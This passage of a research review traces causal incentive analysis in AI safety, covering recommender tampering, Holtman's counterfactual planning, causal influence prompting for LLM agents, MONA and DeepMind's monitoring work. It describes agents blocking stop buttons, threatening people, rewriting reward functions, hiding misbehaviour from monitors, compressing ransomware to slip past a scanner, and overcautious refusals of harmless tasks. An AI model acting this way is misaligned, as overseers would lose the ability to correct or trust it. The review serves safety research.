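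A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Suppose seven opposing posts raise the strongly left-wing user's probability of clicking a left-wing post from 0.4 to 0.75. Those seven posts bring 0.7 clicks on average, and the 15 left-wing posts that follow bring 11.25, for a total of about 12. Showing 22 left-wing posts from the start would bring 8.8.

In the simulation, the advantage was smaller. A crude rule that recommended posts at random for the first ten, then stuck to the source with the best results, earned similar rewards, though its random posts may have polarised some users by chance. Training still converged on tampering each time the researchers repeated it. Because they wrote the polarisation into the simulated users, the result shows that a learner can find a way to tamper where one exists, but gives little evidence of how strong the effect is in real people.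 They also used a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best policy, whereas commercial systems mostly use neural networks.

The diagram was more useful for explaining why remedies for reward tampering do not carry over to a system that might tamper with its users' interests. Several of these remedies work only if the variable the agent might tamper with gives no information about how the world works. A user's interests do give such information, because they affect the clicks that the system has to record to learn anything.

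One remaining option is to score posts on predicted clicks, as *Agent Incentives* proposed. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the prediction model goes out of date. A person who became interested in politics independently would still see few political posts. Updating the model from the person's clicks would bring back the flaw that Kenton and colleagues found in this design. A full solution would have to separate the changes that recommendations cause from those that would have happened anyway, which Kasirzadeh and Evans consider an open problem. They suggest combining several models and using reinforcement learning only for the ones that represent other parties, such as the people who write the posts.

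Neither of them is an author of any paper on the group's list, but they thank its members for feedback and mention Everitt and Farquhar by name.

### Designing an agent with two diagrams

Koen Holtman, a researcher in Eindhoven, uses the path criterion as a design rule. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), he argues that a single diagram hides the difference between the world an agent acts in and the model it plans with, so he draws one for each. In the "learning world", the agent acts and keeps a record of what happens. From that record it builds a "planning world", finds the best action there, and takes that action in the learning world. A designer can deliberately make the planning world wrong in some respect, and the agent will act as if the error were true.

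For example, pressing a stop button in the learning world makes the agent do nothing from then on. In the planning world, the button has no effect on what the agent can do, so the agent gains nothing directly by preventing anyone from pressing it. Holtman adds two automatic stops, one after a fixed time and one that triggers if the agent expects to achieve more than a set amount. The second is meant to catch a sudden growth in the agent's power.

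His other main example is a terminal through which people can correct the agent's reward function. Suppose the current function rewards paperclips, and the agent can either make 10 paperclips or type in a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step. An agent that plans with an accurate model types in the new function. Holtman changes the planning world so that the current function determines all later rewards, and deletes the arrows from later terminal signals to the agent's decisions. The agent then gains nothing by typing, so it makes paperclips. This design closely resembles Everitt and colleagues' agent that plans as if its current reward function will always apply.

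Holtman generalises this into a procedure. The designer draws the planning world, finds every path that runs from a decision through the sensitive variable to a utility node, and deletes or reroutes arrows until no such path remains. He cites *Agent Incentives* for proofs that an agent is indifferent to a variable on no such path. The difficulty is to cut no more than necessary, since deleting every utility node would also make the agent indifferent, but it would then ignore its task.

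He also describes how the designs can fail:

- The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal but not to its material, and might dismantle it for scrap metal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the paperclip factory and keeping cheaper scrap nearby.
- An agent might plan to threaten people into making paperclips, and might block the stop button first because the threat would then work better.
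- The people in the agent's model have no working terminal, and in simulations from his earlier work they attack the agent as a result. The agent then prepares for a conflict that its own model has invented.

Holtman concludes that no single mechanism can remove all the risk, and recommends several independent safeguards.

### Giving the diagram to a language model

Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, put the diagrams to a different use. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, have a language model draw a diagram of its own task and then consult it while working. The procedure has three steps:

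1. The model receives the user's instruction and a list of possible actions. It builds a diagram by calling functions based on PyCID, the group's software, and a checking function rejects loops and disconnected parts. It labels each utility node as a matter of helpfulness or of safety.
2. The program turns the diagram into text and places it at the start of the prompt. The model identifies which node matches its current stage and reasons about how to act more safely and helpfully.
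3. After each action, the model may add or change nodes in light of what it has seen.

In one test, a user asked an agent on a phone to share the most recent message, which contained a verification code. The agent whose diagram had a utility node for privacy violations asked for the user's consent. An agent with an ordinary safety prompt wrote that sensitive information should not be shared, then shared the message.

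Hahm and colleagues ran three benchmarks. RedCode-Exec has 4,050 cases in which an agent receives harmful code or a request to write some. Each cell below gives the share of cases the agent refused, then the share in which the harmful code achieved its effect.

| Model | Basic prompt | Safety prompt | Causal influence prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% / 70% | 31% / 54% | 47% / 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% / 73% | 26% / 46% | 48% / 34% |
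| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% / 64% | 42% / 43% | 51% / 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% / 73% | 22% / 60% | 35% / 52% |

On MobileSafetyBench, where agents operate a simulated Android phone, GPT-4o refused 80% of 35 risky tasks, 54 percentage points more than with the safety prompt. Without updates to the diagram, it refused 37%. Many of these risks appear only during the task, as when a user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion and the messages reveal a planned theft. On AgentHarm, which consists of plainly harmful requests such as fraud, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose by only 13 points, because it already refused many of them with the safety prompt alone.

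The method also helped against prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads contains hidden instructions. With it, GPT-4o resisted seven of ten attacks, up from one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted all ten, up from seven. Qwen stayed at three, and Gemini resisted one. Gemini and Qwen sometimes added wrong nodes to their diagrams in response to the injected text, so an attacker who can mislead the model can corrupt the diagram too.

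Each action costs about three times as much as with the simpler prompts, although a cheaper model can draw the diagrams with little loss. GPT-4o and Claude completed up to 14% fewer of the harmless phone tasks, mainly because they asked permission before reading messages. Agents also refused some AgentHarm tasks that are harmless but resemble harmful ones, such as buying distilled water on the dark web.

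The model writes the diagram and then reads it as a structured list of possible consequences, and no step computes an incentive. Hahm and colleagues compared the procedure with a basic prompt and a safety prompt, but not with a plain list of risks that the model updates as it goes, so their results do not show whether the causal arrows contributed anything. The experiments also used models from 2024, which developers have since replaced.

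### New theory

Benthall and Lujan's decision models come only partly from outside the group. Lujan is at Johns Hopkins University, but Benthall belongs to the group and co-wrote its blog post *Incentives from a causal perspective* with Everitt, Fox and others. Benthall and Lujan extend structural causal influence models by letting earlier variables limit which decisions are possible, as when people cannot spend more than they have. They also let some variables remain open inputs with no assigned probabilities, so that one model can plug into another.

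If a consumer has 100 now, spends 70, saves 30 at a return of 10% and receives an income of 50 in the second period, they then have 83 to spend. The first period affects the second only through savings, so a program can solve the second period for every possible level of savings and use the answers to solve the first. This is much easier than searching over both choices together.

Repeating such a model over time, with a variable that sets how much the future counts, gives a structural causal decision process. Benthall and Lujan show that these processes can express more than partially observable Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that sees only part of its situation. The standard model assumes that the agent forms its beliefs rationally, whereas theirs can treat memory as something the agent uses resources to build up. The contributions they list concern constructing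 and solving models, not incentives.

In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Olav Vassend (2026) of the University of Inland Norway asks which variables should count as valuable. He starts from a basic principle of causal models: once you know a variable's direct causes, other variables that it does not affect give you no more information about it. He proposes a similar condition for value, with causes and effects swapped. Once you know a variable's direct effects, other variables that are not among its causes make no difference to its value.

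For example, an antibiotic can relieve symptoms or cause an adverse reaction, and some patients have a risk factor for the reaction. Before treatment, the risk factor matters to whether the drug is worth giving. If we already take as given whether the symptoms improve and whether the reaction occurs, it no longer matters. Formally, the value of x given y is

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y),

and the condition implies that u(antibiotic | relief, reaction, risk factor) = u(antibiotic | relief, reaction). This requires the graph to include every shared effect of any two variables. If orange juice and a medicine interact to cause a side effect that the graph omits, the condition gives the wrong answer.

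Vassend proves a counterpart of d-separation for value, derives the standard recursive formula of reinforcement learning as a special case, and gives an algorithm for constructing influence diagrams. This helps with a step that *Agent Incentives* leaves to the modeller: deciding which variables have arrows into utility nodes and when separate utilities can be added. But the condition is about what a reasonable person's preferences should look like, so it could help designers write down what they want. Predicting what a recommender has reason to do requires the score it was trained on, even if that score reflects unreasonable preferences.

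### Describing incentives and creating them

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), Jipu Su of the carmaker Geely and City University of Hong Kong calls the 2021 analysis "descriptive" because it identifies the incentives in a given causal graph but does not provide a way to add new ones. Su wants to manage AI personal assistants that run for months somewhat like employees. Software would give an assistant a stronger model, more computing time or wider permissions based on its verified past results.

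Su counts such a lever as an incentive only if the operator can set it, the agent can observe it, it depends on verified outcomes, and it changes what the agent can do or gain. A bonus for self-reported success doesn't qualify because it doesn't depend on verified outcomes, so the agent does best by always reporting success.

Su tested part of this in 240 runs with two language models and 60 tasks. Motivational wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Allocating more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. But more computing power can improve results even when an agent has no stake in receiving it, so this is weak evidence about incentives. Su tested rewards for past performance only in a simulation, with agents programmed to respond to them.

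The criticism is accurate for the four criteria, though other papers by the same researchers do change incentives, mostly by removing them. The criteria would also help check Su's proposal. If an assistant's resources depend on its performance record, a path runs from its actions through the record to its rewards, and the diagram admits an incentive to manipulate the record. Su recognises this danger and requires the design to limit gaming and self-preservation.

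### Citations and use

In April 2026, the Australian National University's research portal listed 50 Scopus citations for the paper on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues. This count does not separate researchers who use the method from those who only mention it.

Six papers that cite *Agent Incentives* but are not on the group's list vary in how much they use it. Two of them, one by Kasirzadeh and Evans and one by Holtman, apply its criteria. Both rely on the simplest criterion, the path test for instrumental control incentives, which a reader can carry out by eye. Hahm and colleagues, and Benthall and Lujan, use the diagrams or the models without the criteria. Vassend and Su each cite the paper only as related work. Six papers are too few to establish a rate, and the share of users among all citing papers is probably lower than in this sample, because papers that use the diagrams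 are easier to find than papers that mention them in passing.

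## How far has it shaped safety work at AI companies?

DeepMind's safety team has done causal incentive research for years, and it explains one of its training methods, MONA, with a causal influence diagram. But when the team's leaders reviewed their work in 2024 and 2026, they did not credit the diagrams with changing any model Google has released. There is much less evidence about other companies.

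### One project among several

Around spring 2022, DeepMind advertised for researchers to join two teams working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The Scalable Alignment team worked mainly on large language models. The Alignment team ran many small projects, and a researcher could start one by persuading a manager and enough colleagues that it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The advertisement described seven of the Alignment team's current projects, including building tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, and testing process-based feedback, which judges the steps of a system's work as well as the result. None was about causal incentives, and DeepMind said it had moved away somewhat from earlier topics over the previous year. But the seven were only a sample, and *Discovering Agents*, which had several DeepMind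 authors, came out later in 2022.

In March 2023 causal alignment, led by Everitt, was one of five lines of work in Rohin Shah's Alignment team. The others were capability evaluations, interpretability, outreach inside the company, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. DeepMind's wider alignment plan included detecting whether a system pursues goals, and *Discovering Agents* offered a way to do that. But the company focused mainly on interpretability, capability evaluations and better human oversight of AI systems.

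In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (August 2024), Shah, Farquhar and Dragan called causal incentives a long-running stream of the team's research. They wrote that the work "continues to inform the development of safety mitigations" that manage an agent's incentives, and gave methods based on process supervision as an example. They added that it could help design checks on whether an agent behaves consistently over long periods. The team did much of the research, including the papers on intention, deception and decision theory, jointly with outside members of the working group. The team's three big bets were again in other areas, namely oversight, interpretability and the assessment of dangerous capabilities.

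Two years later, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote four sentences about causal alignment in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. The team now aims to understand agency more deeply, especially how much experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. They cite the theorem that general agents contain world models and the work on measuring goal-directedness in language models. The team still hopes to develop practical tools for AI agents. Shah and Farquhar do not mention the consistency checks or the working group.

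In 2024 the research was meant to help people design systems with safer incentives, but by 2026 the aim was to help them find out what an existing system believes and wants. Another part of the team still pursues the earlier aim. Shah and Farquhar describe their work on oversight as an attempt to let weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives during training, and they discuss MONA as part of that work.

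### What did reach production

Shah and Farquhar write that the team now focuses more on "landing things in production", and several of its projects have reached production. Interpretability researchers helped add probes, which read a model's internal activity, to Gemini's defences against misuse. The change was complicated because probes touch many parts of the systems that run the model. The team has also worked with Google's security staff to build monitoring into AI agents that the company uses internally.

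Much of this monitoring research concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Critics had pointed out that this text often misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar reply that this happens mostly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the text. On a hard task it has to reason in writing to succeed, so a monitor that reads the text has a good chance of detecting a dangerous plan. Causal incentive analysis tries to remove the reason for bad behaviour rather than catch it, and can in principle do so without anyone recognising the behaviour.

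The team's other main route into company practice is the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding what protections they need. Shah and Farquhar list the research behind the framework's report on Gemini 3 Pro:

- tests of instrumental reasoning, which draw on evaluations of stealth and of a model's awareness of its situation
- an analysis of how legible the model's chain of thought is
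- evaluations of harmful manipulation
- evaluations of the ability to carry out cyberattacks

They do not connect any of these to causal alignment. The tests of instrumental reasoning measure whether a model is able to scheme, not whether it has an instrumental control incentive. The path criterion for such incentives shows whether a system could gain by influencing something, regardless of how capable it is.

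DeepMind's researchers have also studied a question close to the working group's definition of intention. When a model appeared to be protecting itself from shutdown, they investigated whether it had a malign motive and concluded that ambiguous instructions explained its behaviour. Shah and Farquhar describe this as interpretability work. They call this kind of investigation "model forensics" and report that the team has supervised outside researchers to help establish it as a field.

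### MONA, the clearest line into training

MONA trains an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, so that later rewards do not influence earlier steps. MONA is the best evidence that causal incentive research has influenced a training method. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues use the path criterion to prove which incentives the method removes. Farquhar had also led the 2022 paper on path-specific objectives with Carey and Everitt. Everitt is not one of MONA's seven authors, so his colleagues applied the theory without him.

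*Agent Incentives* describes a recommender that a designer scores on predicted clicks. Farquhar and colleagues call it a special case of MONA, because the prediction stands in for the overseer's approval and what readers actually do earns no reward. There is no sign, though, that anyone discovered MONA by drawing a diagram, and Farquhar and colleagues also credit other earlier work. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed that agents should act on an overseer's approval, which they call a similar conceptual target. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato, who had led the work on decoupled approval, proposed with colleagues that training should reward the steps of a solution.

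Shah and Farquhar co-wrote the MONA paper, which came out a few months after their 2024 review. They may well have had MONA in mind when they wrote in the review that causal research was informing process supervision, though they did not name it.

For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended more monitoring before any use of MONA. They illustrated the limits of monitoring with an agent that learns to make money using a computer and discovers that it can email ransomware to people. Even a basic scanner of outgoing code would probably catch this. But if developers penalise the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, ordinary reinforcement learning may teach it to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. They argued that an agent trained with MONA would not learn to do this, because the benefit of compression comes only at a later step.

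DeepMind's choices since then are consistent with this advice. By July 2026 it was using monitors, while Shah and Farquhar described MONA as an "alternative strategy" that the team had explored. They do not claim that Gemini's developers use MONA, or say whether newer models have reached the point at which they would recommend it. That part of the team puts most of its effort into debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge supervise them.

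This omission doesn't prove that nobody uses MONA, since Shah and Farquhar note that most of the team's contributions to mitigations for severe risks are unpublished. But they helped invent the method and were writing a review that emphasises production, so they had good reason to mention it if Gemini's developers had adopted it. The code that Farquhar and colleagues released covers the grid-world experiment with the boxes and the camera, so a company that wanted to use MONA on a language model would have more to build.

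### The 2025 safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Its thirty authors include Everitt, Farquhar, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Shane Legg, who had all co-written papers on the working group's list. They also include Alex Turner, whose essay disputes that trained systems pursue their reward. The team that wrote the plan therefore knew both the causal work and one of the main objections to it.

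They include MONA in a section on designs that make a system safer but reduce its performance somewhat. They explain it in terms of short planning horizons and approval, without the diagram, and note that it is an exception in that section because researchers have tested it in frontier AI systems. This presumably refers to the experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which used two-step tasks and were very different from training a commercial model.

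The plan also covers process-based supervision, which the 2024 review had linked to causal incentives. Shah and colleagues present it as a source of richer feedback, because a system can learn faster if it learns which of its steps were good as well as whether the result was good. MONA has a different benefit, which is to remove an incentive for reward hacking. In the MONA experiments, feedback on each step did not prevent reward hacking while later rewards still counted, so a company can adopt process-based supervision to speed up learning without removing that incentive.

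The plan's discussion of corrigibility relies on Nate Soares and colleagues' 2015 paper and several pieces by Christiano, but does not cite *Human Control*, in which Carey and Everitt formally defined part of the idea. The bibliography lists one work led by Everitt, a 2018 review of the AGI safety literature, but not *Agent Incentives*, *Path-Specific Objectives* or the paper on reward tampering.

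Some of the plan's reasoning nevertheless has the same form as an incentive diagram. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers train a model against its monitor, the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. In a diagram, a path would run from the model's output through the monitor's verdict to the model's score, so the model could gain by fooling the monitor. They therefore recommend using different techniques for training a model and for checking it afterwards. They make this argument without a diagram, and it has other sources. OpenAI researchers published a paper on the same risk in 2025.

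The theory could most clearly contribute to the plan's section on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A developer might argue that a model is unable to cause severe harm, that supervision would catch any attempt, that training gave it no reason to try, or that researchers understand its internal workings well enough to rule harm out. The argument from training depends on what training encourages, which causal incentive analysis studies. Shah and colleagues think showing that training does not encourage harmful instrumental goals could add a lot of confidence, though perhaps not enough for a safety case by itself. They place this approach among the more speculative ones, all of which need substantial further research.

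### Other companies

On this last point, Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 post by Roger Grosse on Anthropic's alignment blog, so at least one researcher at another company has also considered how training incentives could support a safety case. The post does not show that Anthropic uses the diagrams.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists safety teams or staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The Causal Incentives Working Group appears only under Google DeepMind. This placement is slightly misleading, because most of the group's members in 2023 were at universities. The review groups MONA with methods that use AI models to help align other models, so a reader would not learn of its connection to causal incentives. Arb Research's staff spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so they could easily have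 missed a small project inside another company.

### Why it went no further

DeepMind's own statements most directly support the explanation that the company's priorities favoured other work. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They therefore concentrated on mitigations that developers can easily add to their current development process, and prioritised research areas with empirical support. They left out agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason, because they were not yet confident that it would add value. They did not say whether agent foundations included causal alignment, but much of the recent work on causal alignment would fit.

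By 2026 this preference had become stronger. Shah and Farquhar write that the team used to work on conceptual approaches that might scale to superhuman systems. It avoided Gemini's immediate problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. Shah and Farquhar now expect current models to be similar to the ones that will substantially speed up AI research, so they think solving today's problems has a good chance of helping later. A new subteam, Deep Alignment, chooses projects that should carry over to future systems and works with Gemini's developers to put them into use.

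This change cannot be the whole explanation, because causal alignment was already outside the big bets in 2023, when the safety team still favoured conceptual work. But the change does help explain why the research did not gain influence later. The interpretability team faced similar pressure and changed its methods. In 2024 it focused on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a network's activity into meaningful features. After mostly negative results on practical tasks, it moved most of its effort elsewhere, and its work on probes reached production. Neither of the safety team's reviews describes a comparable practical trial of causal alignment.

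Shah and colleagues also give a reason specific to MONA, which is that evidence of its usefulness in any given situation is hard to gather because the method helps most where overseers would not have noticed a problem. Reward hacks that a model never learned, and that nobody would have seen, are harder for a company to count than attacks that a probe catches. The loss in performance is easier to observe. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would have to "knowingly accept a possible reduction in observed performance" for a benefit that may be invisible.

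The shift to language models is well documented, but its effect on causal alignment is inferred. By 2023 the Alignment team expected artificial general intelligence to come from large pretrained models that developers then adjust using human feedback. The diagrams can represent that situation, and Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a language model. The shift may have changed which questions seemed urgent. Finding out whether a particular model's written reasoning is informative, or whether a probe catches a particular kind of misuse, takes experiments on that model.

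The theory also addresses only part of the danger that most worried the team. In 2023 its members thought the most likely route to an AI catastrophe combined systems exploiting flaws in their reward with systems learning the wrong goal from training, known as goal misgeneralisation. Incentive analysis addresses the exploitation of reward flaws. Goal misgeneralisation is close to Turner's objection, which the company's own plan supports. In that plan, Shah and colleagues call it a significant challenge for any safety case that rests on training incentives.

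Causal alignment also had few staff, but it is unclear whether this limited its influence or resulted from its limited influence. Only two of the working group's 13 members in July 2023 were at Google DeepMind. The whole AGI safety and alignment team had between 30 and 50 people in 2024, depending on how it is defined, while Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people across the industry adjust models through ordinary training. A small team can still influence a large company, and Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote in 2024 that their small team had led Google's strategy on the Frontier Safety Framework. Causal alignment also had a senior contact in Legg, who co-authored four of its papers and was the team's executive sponsor that year.

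Of the explanations for the limited uptake, the difficulty of drawing the right diagram has the least direct evidence. It is a serious problem for the theory, but neither review mentions it as a reason. MONA avoids most of it because its diagram shows only a sequence of states, actions and rewards, which has the same shape for every task. The diagram for a deployed assistant, with its users, tools, memory and several stages of training, has no fixed shape. A team under pressure to ship safeguards could reasonably choose a monitor instead, but that is a guess about their motives.
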